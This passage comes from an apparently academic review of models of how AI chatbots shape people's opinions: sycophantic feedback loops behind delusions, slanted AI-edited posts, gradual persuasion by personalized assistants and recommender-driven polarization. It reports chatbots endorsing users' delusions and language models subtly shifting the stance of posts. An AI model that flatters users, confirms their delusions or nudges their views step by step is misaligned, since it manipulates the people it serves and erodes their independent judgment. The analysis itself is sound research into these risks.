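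Chandra and colleagues point out that one per cent can still be a lot of people, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million. They conclude that developers should reduce sycophancy itself, because neither factual accuracy nor warnings to users remove the problem.

### The same feedback without Bayes' rule

A model from physics gives a different account of the trap. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a user by H, the logarithm of her odds in favour of the delusion. H is 0 when she is undecided and positive when she leans towards the delusion. Without noise or outside evidence it changes as follows:

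- rate of change of H = r1(1 + e^(−H)) − r2(1 + e^H) + aH

The terms with r1 and r2 represent her own tendencies towards delusion and towards reality. By themselves they pull her probability back to a personal resting point, r1/(r1 + r2), much as anchored averaging does. The term aH represents sycophancy, whose strength a is the product of how much the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery.

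If r1 and r2 have the same value r, a user with a below 2r returns to indecision. Above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and she settles on one side or the other. The simulations of Chandra and colleagues also show a threshold and two camps. But the user here doesn't become certain because, unlike a naive Bayesian, she has a resting point, and the pull back to it grows steeply as she approaches certainty. With r = 0.5 and a at twice the threshold, her belief settles at about 90 per cent. For the noise-free belief to settle at 99 per cent, a would have to be nearly eleven times the threshold.

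The models also differ on whether evidence can bring a deluded user back to reality. Ghosh and colleagues model outside evidence as a steady push towards reality. In the example with belief at 90 per cent, any push above about 0.9 units of H per unit of time eliminates the deluded state, and the user recovers. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, a steady stream of evidence fails because the certainty it has to overcome keeps growing. A campaign to supply chatbot users with good sources therefore looks promising only under the first model.

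Warnings also have different effects in the two models. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, flattery barely affects an informed user, so a is close to zero and a chatbot that only flatters her can't trap her. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an informed user has to work out from the replies whether the chatbot is flattering her, and sometimes she gets it wrong. A factual chatbot that selects its evidence remains dangerous to informed users in both models. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, this is because the selection acts as a second source of feedback, which remains even when the user dislikes flattery.

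*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extends the model to a network in which each user also moves towards her neighbours' views. It turns a few of the best-connected people into "teachers", who move towards the truth at a constant speed whatever anyone else thinks. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, the population stayed deluded without teachers and recovered with them. The paper's formula for recovery time matched simulations on several kinds of network, but failed where people's contacts mostly knew one another or where conformity was weak.

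The paper advises using few, fast teachers rather than many slow ones. It holds fixed the product of the teachers' share of network connections and their speed, which makes the growth of their total pull the same for any split between the two. The better split therefore depends on where the teachers start. Having many teachers holds everyone back at first if they begin more deluded than the population is at its tipping point, but the same formula gives the advantage to many slow teachers if they begin closer to the truth than that. Either way, the result requires people to follow a teacher more strongly the further she moves from them. Under bounded confidence, people could stop following fast teachers.

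All these models keep the chatbot's degree of sycophancy fixed, so they leave out the developer's side of the feedback loop. Paul Gallacher's *When sycophancy becomes endogenous* (2026), as described by Ghosh and colleagues, extends Chandra and colleagues' model so that the degree of sycophancy rises and falls with the user's satisfaction. In this version, false certainty develops faster, and a chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone having designed it to be.

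Real conversations provide some evidence that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which users expressed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their roughly 210,000 messages, and users in 15.3 per cent of their roughly 181,000. A statistical model with influence both ways fitted the logs far better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, three degrees of freedom). This supports the feedback loop that the models share, but doesn't favour Bayes' rule over the physicists' equation. How often ordinary conversations go this way can't be estimated from logs of delusional ones.

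### Training a model to count evidence once

If double counting drives lock-in, an AI that recognises repeated evidence should weaken the feedback loop. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to recognise such repetition. The models answered yes-or-no questions from a set of reports. Each prompt stated how reliable the sources had been and which reports relayed an earlier one, so the correct Bayesian answer was known exactly.

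The training compares versions of the same case. It penalises a model if its answer shifts when only relays are added, or if a new observation moves the answer by the wrong amount after a history of relays. The control models were trained on the same cases with only the correct probabilities. After eight relays of their own earlier answers, they had shifted by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move a belief from 50 to 73 per cent with no new evidence. The comparison training cut this drift by 89 to 91 per cent.

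A model could achieve the same result by ignoring everything it reads, so Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and content, one labelled as a copy and the other as a new observation. They scored how well each model's response tracked the difference, with 1 as a perfect score. The control models scored 0.03 and 0.07, so they treated copies and new observations almost alike. The specially trained models scored 0.78 and 0.77, and their errors in responding to new evidence after relays also fell by 41 to 44 per cent.

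Simulated people then repeated the model's answers back to it, more often when it was confident. Over three rounds of this feedback loop, the special training reduced drift and the errors that followed by 65 to 91 per cent, depending on the model and the measure. The double-counting explanation predicts such a reduction. The result concerns the AI's half of the loop, and in Qiu and colleagues' model, correcting that half would be enough by itself. The experiment is still a weak test of lock-in, because three rounds are too few to tell exponential from linear growth and the simulated people followed a fixed formula.

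The models also received a correct label for the origin of every report. A developer who collects forum posts about traffic in the town centre has no such labels. Ana doesn't mention in her post that her figure came partly from the AI, and after a few months she may not remember that it did.

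## Mathematical results for averaging and bounded-confidence users

People who update their beliefs by averaging respond to an echo of their own views exactly as they do to new evidence, so the labels that Huang and colleagues gave their models would not help them. In a population of such people, the long-run result depends mostly on which people never change their views.

### An AI that never moves

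Suppose that an AI always states the same position s and that everyone gives it a small weight w. The rest of a person's weight goes to her own current view and to the people she listens to:

- new view = (1 − w) × (weighted average of people's views) + w × s

Let D be the distance between s and the person furthest from it. No average of people's views can be further from s than D, so after one round nobody is further away than (1 − w) × D. The same argument applies to every later round, so everyone converges to s. The size of w affects only how long this takes. At w = 0.01, the largest distance at least halves every 69 rounds.

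Under averaging, an AI can draw a whole group to its position even if only one person consults it. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that consensus is guaranteed if everyone keeps some weight on her own view and at least one participant's influence keeps reaching all the others, directly or through intermediaries. If that participant is an AI whose position never changes, everyone converges to that position. This can be slow. In a group of 100 people who weight one another equally, where only one consults the AI and gives it a weight of 0.01, halving the group's average distance from the AI takes about 6,900 rounds. At one round a day, that is 19 years, longer than any developer leaves a model unchanged.

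Competition between AIs also prevents capture. If one AI always states 0 with weight 0.01 and another always states 1 with weight 0.03, everyone settles at 0.75. If the two AIs have different users, people may not even agree with each other, because participants with different fixed views generally prevent consensus.

Retraining matters more. Let the AI move a fraction r of the way towards people's mean view in each round, while people move a fraction w of the way towards the AI. The sum r × (people's mean) + w × (AI's position) then stays constant, so the two sides meet at

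- (r × people's starting mean + w × AI's starting position) / (r + w)

If people start at 0.5, the AI starts at 1 and w = 0.2, they meet at 0.75 when the AI moves as fast as the people do (r = 0.2), and at 0.98 when r is only 0.01. A slowly retrained AI therefore pulls people almost as far as one that never moves. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI's first output is an average of the beliefs it was trained on, so it can't introduce a position from outside. If it then refreshes slowly, the consensus lies close to the starting beliefs of whoever dominated that first training set.

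### A slight distortion in every message

Anchors limit this kind of capture, and the model of AI-mediated communication by Tsirtsis and colleagues gives a way to calculate by how much. They compare the AI that slants people's messages to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes her mind. The anchor weight λ (lambda) is the weight each person gives to her original view.

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, the AI's position is 1, and it moves each message 10 per cent of the way there. Everyone is in the same situation, so a single view x describes them all:

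- the view that others perceive = 0.9x + 0.1
- next view = 0.5λ + (1 − λ) × (0.9x + 0.1)

At equilibrium the next view equals x, which gives x = (0.1 + 0.4λ)/(0.1 + 0.9λ). A single edit of the original views would shift them by 0.05, which is the baseline for the last column.

| Anchor weight λ | Equilibrium view | Total shift | Shift relative to a single edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 times |
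| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 4.7 times |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.9 times |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.2 times |

Tsirtsis and colleagues assume an anchor weight above zero, so the first row is the limit of their model as that weight goes to zero. It is also plain averaging with an AI that has weight 0.1 and a fixed opinion. With anchors, the pull toward people's original views grows as they move away from those views, until it balances the AI's pull.

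Anchored people's views also settle early. At λ = 0.2, 96 per cent of the shift has happened after ten rounds, and the view is at 0.64. Without anchors, it would be at 0.83 by then and still rising.

The paper proves a general version of this result for people who have the same anchor weight λ and who each exert as much total influence as they receive. If d is the distortion, the final shift is the effect of a single edit multiplied by (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)d). This multiplier grows as the distortion shrinks. At λ = 0.2, it rises from 2.9 at the distortion used here (d = 0.1) towards 4 as d approaches zero. A developer who checks single edits and finds them nearly neutral could therefore underestimate the eventual shift by a factor of nearly four.

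Surveys of how much people disagree wouldn't reveal the shift either. If people weight everyone equally, each person's final view is λ times her original view plus an amount that is the same for everyone. Retained diversity is then λ², or 4 per cent at λ = 0.2 and 25 per cent at λ = 0.5, whether or not the AI distorts anything.

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the slants of nine language models on 13 contested topics. One, Google's Gemma 3 12B, shifted Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic tested except atheism, where it shifted them against. The models' stated opinions did not reliably predict their edits. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed favourable opinions but made users' posts less favourable.

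They then applied Gemma's measured distortion to simulated opinions about abortion on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 per cent of whom let the AI edit their posts. Average opinion moved in the AI's direction by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. The shift was largest when the original opinions were almost balanced and the AI favoured the minority view. In the formula above, a multiplier of 8.9 requires an anchor weight of about 0.1 or less, which describes a very pliable population. The simulations varied this weight rather than estimating it from people. Software measured the distortion by classifying the stance of each text, and human readers might not notice the same differences.

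A platform can change the AI's position through the instructions it gives the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature of the platform X that uses the model Grok to add context to users' posts. They used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. About a third of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts supported the post, compared with a majority of its claims about the pro-life posts. One of the four guidelines in X's prompt told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. When the researchers removed it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

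*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares averaging and anchoring in populations of language-model agents, which distort their beliefs slightly when they put them into words. The Llama agents, for example, shifted all their stated beliefs downwards, while the GPT agents exaggerated in both directions. In averaging populations, lopsided distortions compounded into a confident consensus well away from the reference value of 0.50. Anchored populations of the same models stayed close to that value.

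### Retraining the AI on opinions it has shaped

The AI in this model can also learn from the people it influences. In this example, its position starts at 1 and moves 5 per cent of the way towards people's mean view after every round, with the distortion still at 10 per cent. At an anchor weight of 0.2, the mean view rises from 0.5 to a peak of 0.61 after seven rounds, then falls back towards 0.5, with the remaining shift halving about every twenty rounds. The AI's position can settle only where it matches the mean view. The AI then no longer shifts the mean, so only the anchors still pull on people's views. Without anchors, the people and the AI would converge on 0.83.

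If the developer trains on edited posts instead of people's actual views, the final result is the same, but the AI's position moves a tenth more slowly because the posts are already a tenth of the way from those views to the AI's position.

The slant does survive if each round of training reintroduces it. Suppose the developer's data collection always places the AI 0.1 above the current mean. At an anchor weight of 0.2, people then settle at 0.54, compared with 0.53 if the AI stays fixed at 0.6. Retraining makes this kind of bias worse because each new version is placed above a mean that earlier versions have already raised. For a developer with anchored users, a bias that recurs in the training of every version is therefore a greater concern than a new model's initial slant.

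### How many clusters bounded confidence produces

Two versions of bounded confidence appeared independently around 2000, and Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, surveys both. With ε (epsilon) as the confidence limit, they work as follows:

- Hegselmann-Krause: in each round, everyone moves at the same time to the average of all the views within ε of her own, including her own.
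- Deffuant-Weisbuch: two people meet at random. If their views differ by less than ε, each moves a fraction μ (mu) of the way towards the other, and at most halfway.

In the example of five people with views on closing streets to cars, the outcome depends heavily on the source of the messages. When they heard only an AI that stated their mean, a limit of 0.25 left Ana at 0.1 and Eli at 0.9 permanently. If they follow the Hegselmann-Krause procedure with the same limit and no AI, all five agree on 0.5 after five rounds. Ana at first ignores Chloe's opinion because it is too far from her own, but she takes Ben's into account, and Ben takes both of theirs into account. The AI stated only the mean, so Ana never heard these intermediate opinions.

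In large groups, such links often break. Lorenz and Urbig (2007), in *About the Power to Enforce and Prevent Consensus by Manipulating Communication Rules*, explain that the process starts at the ends of the opinion scale. People there have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and form clusters. These clusters attract people from the middle, which may empty until the two sides are too far apart to influence each other.

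A cluster draws in people from up to about ε on either side, so it spans roughly 2ε. The number of large clusters is therefore close to 1/(2ε), rounded down, which gives five clusters at ε = 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues found this rule in simulations, where 1,000 people with random starting views almost always reached consensus when ε was above 0.3. The rule leaves out very small clusters, and repeated runs with the same ε can end with different numbers of clusters.

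A larger limit can even produce more clusters. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions an example, found by Hegselmann, in which slightly increasing the limit turned a consensus into five clusters. A small error in measuring people's limit could therefore lead a researcher to forecast too many clusters or too few.

### A fixed AI inside and outside the limit

If bounded-confidence users hear only an AI that always states opinion s, those who start within the confidence limit ε of s converge on it and the others never move. With ε = 0.25 and initial opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, half the users converge on the AI's opinion if s = 0.5, and a quarter do if s = 1.

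When people also listen to each other, giving the AI more weight can reduce the number of people who end up agreeing with it. If an AI that always states 0.5 joins the five people in the Hegselmann-Krause procedure, and counts as up to nine voices in the average of anyone who can hear it, all five still agree on 0.5. With ten voices, Ben moves from 0.3 to 0.454 in the first round, while Ana, who is too far away to hear the AI, moves only to 0.2. They are now 0.254 apart, just over the limit, so Ana stays at 0.2 and, by symmetry, Eli stays at 0.8. Retained diversity is 45 per cent. The moderate AI has split a group that would have agreed without it, because it pulled Ben and Dev towards the middle faster than Ana and Eli could follow.

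An AI that adapts to its user can get past the limit. If she closes a fifth of the gap in each round, an AI that starts at her view and moves by less than 0.05 a round never gets more than 0.25 ahead of her. It could lead her from one end of the scale to the other in a little over twenty rounds. Bounded confidence therefore protects people from an AI whose view is distant and fixed, but not from a personal assistant that starts by agreeing with its user and then shifts gradually.

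### Deciding who talks to whom

Lorenz and Urbig asked what someone could achieve by controlling only the order of conversations. With the same five people, a limit of 0.4 and pairs who always compromise halfway, an organizer can produce consensus through what Lorenz and Urbig call a phone chain. Ana talks to Ben, Ben to Chloe, Chloe to Dev and Dev to Eli, and then the chain starts again. Each pair is close enough to compromise when its turn comes, and everyone converges on 0.5. The organizer can instead produce disagreement by having Ana and Ben talk until they agree on 0.2 and the other three talk until they agree on 0.7. The two groups are then 0.5 apart, which is over the limit, so later meetings between them have no effect.

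Their general results put bounds on this power. Consensus is impossible if the limit is smaller than the largest gap between neighbouring starting views. When people compromise halfway, a limit of twice that gap is always enough for the phone chain to produce consensus. In a large population with evenly spread views, the gaps are tiny, so an organizer could produce consensus even among very closed-minded people. An organizer can also prevent consensus if the population can be divided into a lower and an upper part whose average views differ by at least the limit. For a large population with evenly spread views, this works for limits up to about 0.5.

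An organizer needs to know everyone's view to do this, but Lorenz and Urbig also simulated habits that don't require that knowledge. After compromising with someone, "balancing" people next look for someone on the other side of their own view, while "curious" people look for someone further in the same direction. Balancing made consensus more likely, especially when people took small steps, because it stopped them from settling into a nearby cluster early. Curiosity made consensus more likely when people took large steps, but could make it less likely when they took small steps and gave up the search too soon. When either habit made consensus more likely, consensus also took longer to reach.

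*Bounded confidence dynamics and graph control* (2020) proves that people always reach consensus under "No one left behind", a variant of the Hegselmann-Krause procedure that keeps them connected as their views change. This holds for any number of opinion dimensions.

Recommender systems already determine whose views people see. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that shows users only the opinions of sufficiently similar people. One version is mathematically the same as the Hegselmann-Krause procedure with opinions on several topics, but the algorithm sets the similarity limit. Users would listen to anyone, so the platform could end the fragmentation by widening the limit. Chen and colleagues prove that opinions in this version stop changing. They also use a packing problem to show that there can be no more clusters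 than the number of points that fit into the space of opinions with every two further apart than the limit. On a single scale from 0 to 1 with a limit of 0.25, that maximum is four, twice as many as the 1/(2ε) rule predicts.

*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) models anchored users and an administrator who adjusts how much they see of each other to reduce disagreement between those in contact. On networks from Reddit and Twitter, changing 40 per cent of the total connection weight raised polarization, measured as the sum of squared distances from the mean view, more than fortyfold. The starting level is very low because people's original views count for less in this model as their connections grow. If only Ben (0.3) and Dev (0.7) were connected, with a weight of 10 compared with 1 for their original views, they would end up 0.019 apart.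 If the administrator cut the connection, both would hold their original views, 0.4 apart, and polarization would be 441 times as high.

The final variance in this model can never exceed the variance of people's original views, so retained diversity is at most 100 per cent. The administrator therefore stops people from converging without driving them further apart than they started. Chitra and Musco also found that a small change to the administrator's objective greatly reduces the effect and increases disagreement between contacts by at most 5 per cent.

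In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) add content creators who adapt to their audiences. If the recommender always gives anchored users the closest match, the creators form clusters. The paper's alternative recommender also takes into account the people who influence a user through up to d links in her social network. A larger d reduces the number of creator clusters but makes users less satisfied.

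### Which clusters survive small changes to the rule

Fragmentation under bounded confidence depends on people always ignoring distant views. Suppose that an AI always states 0.5 and that Ana starts at 0.1 with a limit of 0.25, but listens to the AI in one round out of a hundred even when its view is beyond her limit. If she closes a fifth of the gap each time she listens, three such lapses bring her within the limit, and from then on she follows the AI like everyone else. Her separate position therefore lasts about 300 rounds. The gradual cutoff that Keijzer and colleagues considered also led to consensus.

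Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, accept the criticism that even rare, random influence from people with distant opinions removes the clusters in bounded-confidence models. But they found that clusters return if people sometimes change their opinions at random, for reasons unrelated to social influence. They report that this result holds for both the Hegselmann-Krause and the Deffuant-Weisbuch procedures.

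Suppose that in one round out of fifty Ana replaces her view with a new one drawn from the whole scale. She then redraws her view twice as often as she lapses, so the chance that three lapses come before the next redraw is about (1/3)³, or 4 per cent. Redraws also take people away from the AI's position. If there are no lapses, half the population is in the AI's cluster in the long run, the same share as without redraws, but the cluster's members keep changing.

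Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2009), in *Noisy continuous–opinion dynamics*, added random changes of this kind to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model to represent free will. They note that the changes are sometimes equivalent to people returning at random times to an opinion they prefer. *The role of noise and initial conditions in the asymptotic solution* (2012) uses this second interpretation, in which the noise works like an anchor that applies only occasionally. Clusters in the noisy model keep their positions as the confidence limit changes, except at the thresholds where the number of clusters changes. Noise can also be too strong for clusters to form, and *The noisy Hegselmann-Krause model for opinion dynamics* (2013), by Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García, derives approximate conditions for when they appear.

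Small random steps have the opposite effect from large jumps. In *Diffusing opinions in bounded confidence processes* (2010), opinions drift randomly around their current values, and the clusters eventually merge into one large cluster, but only after a very long time. Merging can happen sooner with a fixed AI. If Ana's view drifts by about 0.02 a round, she enters the AI's range after roughly 150 rounds on average. The AI's pull is then so much stronger than the drift that she almost never leaves. To predict whether an AI would capture everyone, a researcher would therefore need to know how people's views change when nobody is influencing them, particularly whether they change gradually or in jumps.

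Unequal limits tend to favour consensus, but only if people talk to each other. Mirtabatabaei and Bullo (2011), in *Opinion Dynamics in Heterogeneous Networks*, show that when limits differ, influence can be one-way, and some people can keep listening to distant views without changing their own. They cite a finding by Lorenz that, for a given average limit, more varied limits raise the chance of consensus. For example, two people with opinions at 0.2 and 0.54 ignore each other if both have a limit of 0.3. If their limits are 0.25 and 0.35, the more open-minded person moves to the midpoint, 0.37, which is within the other's limit, and they reach agreement. An AI that never moves cannot close the gap this way, so it has no influence on a user whose limit is too narrow, however open-minded other users are, unless one of them talks to her.

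The clusters that survive all these changes are those that are continually replenished. An anchor pulls each person back to her original view, and random redraws return people to positions that the AI had emptied. Newcomers with their own views would have a similar effect.

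## Models in which people move away from disliked views

Under averaging, anchored averaging and bounded confidence, an AI with a moderate position never makes anyone more extreme. But suppose Ben wants 30 per cent of the town centre closed to cars, hears an AI recommend 50 per cent, and afterwards wants only 25. Perhaps the AI's figure was too far from his own (repulsion by distance). Perhaps he thought the AI spoke for the cycling lobby (repulsion by group membership). Or perhaps he accepted its points against closure and found fault with its points in favour (biased assimilation). These explanations differ on whose views change, where those views settle and how a personalized AI affects them, though people often conflate them.

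### Repulsion by distance and by group

Repulsion by distance is the rule used in the test case. Influence turns negative when two views are more than 1/γ apart, regardless of who is speaking.

In *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer and colleagues add group membership by letting the weight of influence, w, fall faster with distance when the source is an outsider:

- source in one's own group: w = 1 − γ × distance
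- source in another group: w = 1 − (γ + g) × distance

With γ = 1 and g = 3, people move toward insiders at any distance and away from outsiders whose views are more than 0.25 from their own. If Ana and Ben think that an AI fixed at 0.5 belongs to the other side, and the other three don't, Ana moves to 0 and everyone else settles at 0.5. Ben moves toward the AI despite disliking it, because in this formula an outsider whose view is close to his still attracts him.

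Kann and Feng (2023), in *A Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities*, make the opposite assumption about closeness. They had members of the US Congress in mind, who may want to distinguish themselves from a rival however similar their views. Each tie between two people is friendly or hostile, and people react only to views within a limit c of their own. With a single hostile source inside that limit, a person moves away by

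- (c − distance) / 2

The push between two hostile people is strongest when they agree and disappears at distance c, so two who start closer than c end up exactly c apart after one round. Suppose all five townspeople are hostile to an AI fixed at 0.5, and c is 0.25. Ana and Eli don't react because they are already more than 0.25 away. Ben moves to 0.25 and Dev to 0.75. Chloe, who agreed with the AI, ends up 0.25 to one side of it. Hostile ties empty the middle, whereas repulsion by distance moves the extremists outwards. A survey before and after the launch of an unpopular chatbot could therefore distinguish the two by checking who had moved. In larger simulated networks, Kann and Feng found more fragmentation than under ordinary bounded confidence.

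### Biased assimilation

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper showed identical, inconclusive evidence to people with opposing views, and both sides became more extreme. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turned this finding into an updating rule. A message at position s counts partly as support for the top of the scale (s) and partly as support for the bottom (1 − s), and the listener gives more weight to whichever part suits her:

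- support for = x^b × s
- support against = (1 − x)^b × (1 − s)
- new view = (w × x + support for) / (w + support for + support against)

Here x is her current view, w is the weight she gives it, and b is the strength of her bias. At b = 0 the rule is plain averaging, and w = 4 gives the step of 0.2 used in the test case.

Suppose Ben, at 0.3 with b = 2, hears an AI state 0.5. Support for closure is 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 and support against is 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245, so his new view is 1.245/4.29, or 0.290. He has moved away from the AI although nothing about it repels him. If the AI had repeated his own 0.3, he would still have moved, to 0.281. Repulsion by distance predicts no movement in that case, so a message identical to the listener's own view can distinguish the two mechanisms.

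When b is above 1, a listener with a fixed source has a tipping point. She moves to 1 if she starts above it and to 0 if she starts below it. For an AI at 0.5, the tipping point is also 0.5, so Ana and Ben end at 0, Dev and Eli end at 1, and Chloe stays at 0.5. Retained diversity is 250 per cent, twice the figure for repulsion by distance.

When b is below 1, everyone who listens to the same fixed source ends up with the same view, which is more extreme than the source's. At b = 0.5, an AI that always states 0.6 leads its users to 0.69. As b approaches 1, their shared view moves to the end of the scale. Dandekar and colleagues write that it approaches the source's view as b approaches 1, but by their formula that happens as b approaches 0.

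### Like-minded contacts are not enough

Dandekar and colleagues prove that homophily, the tendency to mix with similar people, can't polarize people who average their views with those of their contacts, although it is commonly blamed for polarization. For each pair of people in contact, they square the difference between the two views and multiply it by the strength of the tie. They measure disagreement as the sum over all pairs. If ties are equally strong in both directions, averaging never increases this total, however selectively people choose their friends.

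Biased assimilation changes the result. Imagine two equally large camps, one starting at some view above 0.5 and the other at its mirror image below. Let h be the density of ties within a camp divided by the density between camps. If people put no separate weight on their current view (w = 0), the outcome depends on b:

- below 2/(h + 1): consensus at 0.5
- from 2/(h + 1) up to 1: lasting disagreement at two fixed positions
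- 1 or above: one camp at 0, the other at 1

With h = 9, the first threshold is only 0.2. At b = 0.5, camps that start at 0.4 and 0.6 finish at about 0.02 and 0.98. Dandekar and colleagues class this as persistent disagreement because camps that started further apart than 0.02 and 0.98 would move closer together, but the camps that started at 0.4 and 0.6 have become severely polarized.

The theorem about averaging is limited because its measure covers only disagreement between people in contact. Suppose that Ana and Ben consult only an AI that always states 0, that Dev and Eli consult only one that always states 1, and that all four average. Each user's disagreement with their own AI shrinks every round, while the two pairs move toward opposite ends of the scale. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can raise a measure covering all pairs of people, including those not in contact.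 This exception matters more for AI than the theorem does, because two chatbots with different slants and different customers could polarize a population even if everyone in it averages without bias.

### Polarization by exchanging arguments

*Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) describes a model that produces polarization without repulsion or biased listening. People in the model pass on arguments instead of positions. A person's opinion is the average of the arguments she currently remembers, with each argument for counting as +1 and each argument against as −1. In each encounter she learns one argument from her partner. If it is new to her, she forgets her oldest one.

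Two people who agree can make each other more extreme, because each may know supporting arguments that the other hasn't heard. In one run, 100 simulated people all started at exactly 0, with five arguments on each side. After about 300 updates per person, almost everyone was at −1 or +1. Averaging and repulsion by distance would have left them all at 0, because they started with the same opinion.

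The split requires a strong preference for similar partners (homophily), because otherwise an occasional conversation across the divide brings in a counterargument, which then spreads within the camp. Mäs and Flache simulated groups of 20 people 500 times at each of several strengths of homophily. Every run at strengths 0, 1 and 2 ended in consensus, and only one run at strength 3 ended in a complete split. Splits became more common at higher strengths.

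They also tested the mechanism on 96 people in groups of eight, choosing a site for a leisure centre somewhere between two towns. Each person received three arguments, two of them for the same town, then had three exchanges with people who leaned the same way and four with people who leaned the other way. During the first three rounds, the camps moved apart when participants exchanged arguments, but not when they exchanged only positions. In the last four rounds, the camps moved closer in every condition, whereas repulsion would have driven them apart.

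The experiment made the first result easier to obtain, because a like-minded partner could offer new arguments only for the side a participant already favoured. The researchers also dropped six of their 18 sessions, in which the starting arguments had failed to produce the intended leanings. Still, a chatbot might create similar conditions if it keeps finding new reasons for what its user already thinks. It would then have the same effect as a circle of like-minded friends, even on someone whose real friends disagree with her. A chatbot that offers everyone arguments from both sides should have the same effect as the conversations between the two sides that prevented a split in the simulations.

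### How a Bayesian moves away

Suppose that the question is now a factual one, whether closing streets would reduce the shops' takings. Ben and Dev both give it a probability of 0.5, and an AI claims that it would. Ben thinks the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and Dev thinks it is right 30 per cent of the time. With p as the starting probability and r as the source's assumed reliability, Bayes' rule gives

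- new probability = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

Ben moves to 0.7 and Dev to 0.3, so they now disagree even though they heard the same words and reasoned equally well. At r = 0.5, Dev would not have moved. A Bayesian moves away from a source only if she expects it to be wrong more often than right, so ordinary distrust isn't enough.

Disagreement alone can produce that expectation. Suppose Ana is 90 per cent sure that closures hurt trade and Eli is 10 per cent sure. Neither knows the AI, and both think it equally likely to be a source that is right 70 per cent of the time or one that is right 30 per cent of the time. The AI says that closures don't hurt trade. Neither changes their mind about trade, because both thought the AI equally likely to say this whether it was true or false. But Ana's estimate of the chance that the AI is the reliable kind falls from 50 to 34 per cent, while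 Eli's rises to 66 per cent. If the AI then makes a claim about an unrelated matter that both consider 50 per cent likely to be true, Ana's estimate falls to 44 per cent and Eli's rises to 56 per cent.

Ana's reaction depends on her having thought that the AI might be right less than half the time, although to an observer she seems to reject it because it belongs to the other side. If she had thought it was right either 70 or 50 per cent of the time, she would have moved towards the second claim, to 0.58.

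The label "biased" is also questionable, because the rule of Dandekar and colleagues can describe either a motivated reasoner or a Bayesian who double-counts evidence. With b = 1 and w = 0, the rule is exactly Bayes' formula, with the stated position s in place of the reliability r. The camps then polarize because people treat their friends' average view as new, independent evidence every round.

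Identity-protective updating can also produce the same response as Bayesian updating. Someone who resists a claim because accepting it would embarrass her in front of her friends may give the same answer as Dev, who thinks the AI has a bad record. Experiments on motivated reasoning can't tell these two people apart with one message, but testing the opposite message as well can help. If "yes" from the AI would lower a Bayesian's probability, then "no" must raise it, whatever she believes about the AI. If people who hear "yes" and comparable people who hear "no" both move towards their group's view, Bayesian updating on the AI's answer alone can't explain the shift.

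### What a neutral, partisan or personalized AI does

The table applies each rule to the five townspeople. In the middle two columns the AI always states 0.5, and in the last column each person has her own AI, which repeats her current view. The group rule uses γ = 1 for a neutral or allied AI and γ = 4 for an AI on the other side. The percentages are retained diversity.

| Rule | Everyone sees the AI as neutral or as an ally | Ana and Ben see it as the other side's | Personal AI that repeats its user's view |
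|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion by distance, γ = 4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 (125%) | Same | No change (100%) |
| Repulsion by group | All at 0.5 (0%) | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (50%) | No change (100%) |
| Biased assimilation, b = 0.5 | All at 0.5 (0%) | Same | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 (250%) |
| Biased assimilation, b = 2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 (250%) | Same | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 (250%) |

The AI's reputation matters only under the group rule, and it matters more when the AI takes a side. If the AI always states 0.9 and everyone considers it neutral, all five end at 0.9. If Ana and Ben think it belongs to the other side, they go to 0 while the rest go to 0.9, and retained diversity is 243 per cent. For Bayesians, an ally is a source they expect to be right more often than not, so they move towards its claims. They ignore an AI they consider no better than chance, and they move away from one on the other side only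 if they expect it to do worse than chance.

Personalization has opposite effects in the first and third rows. Under repulsion by distance, a personal AI that agrees with its user prevents polarization because she never receives the message that would have repelled her. Under biased assimilation, constant agreement from such an AI moves everyone except Chloe to an extreme whenever b is above zero.

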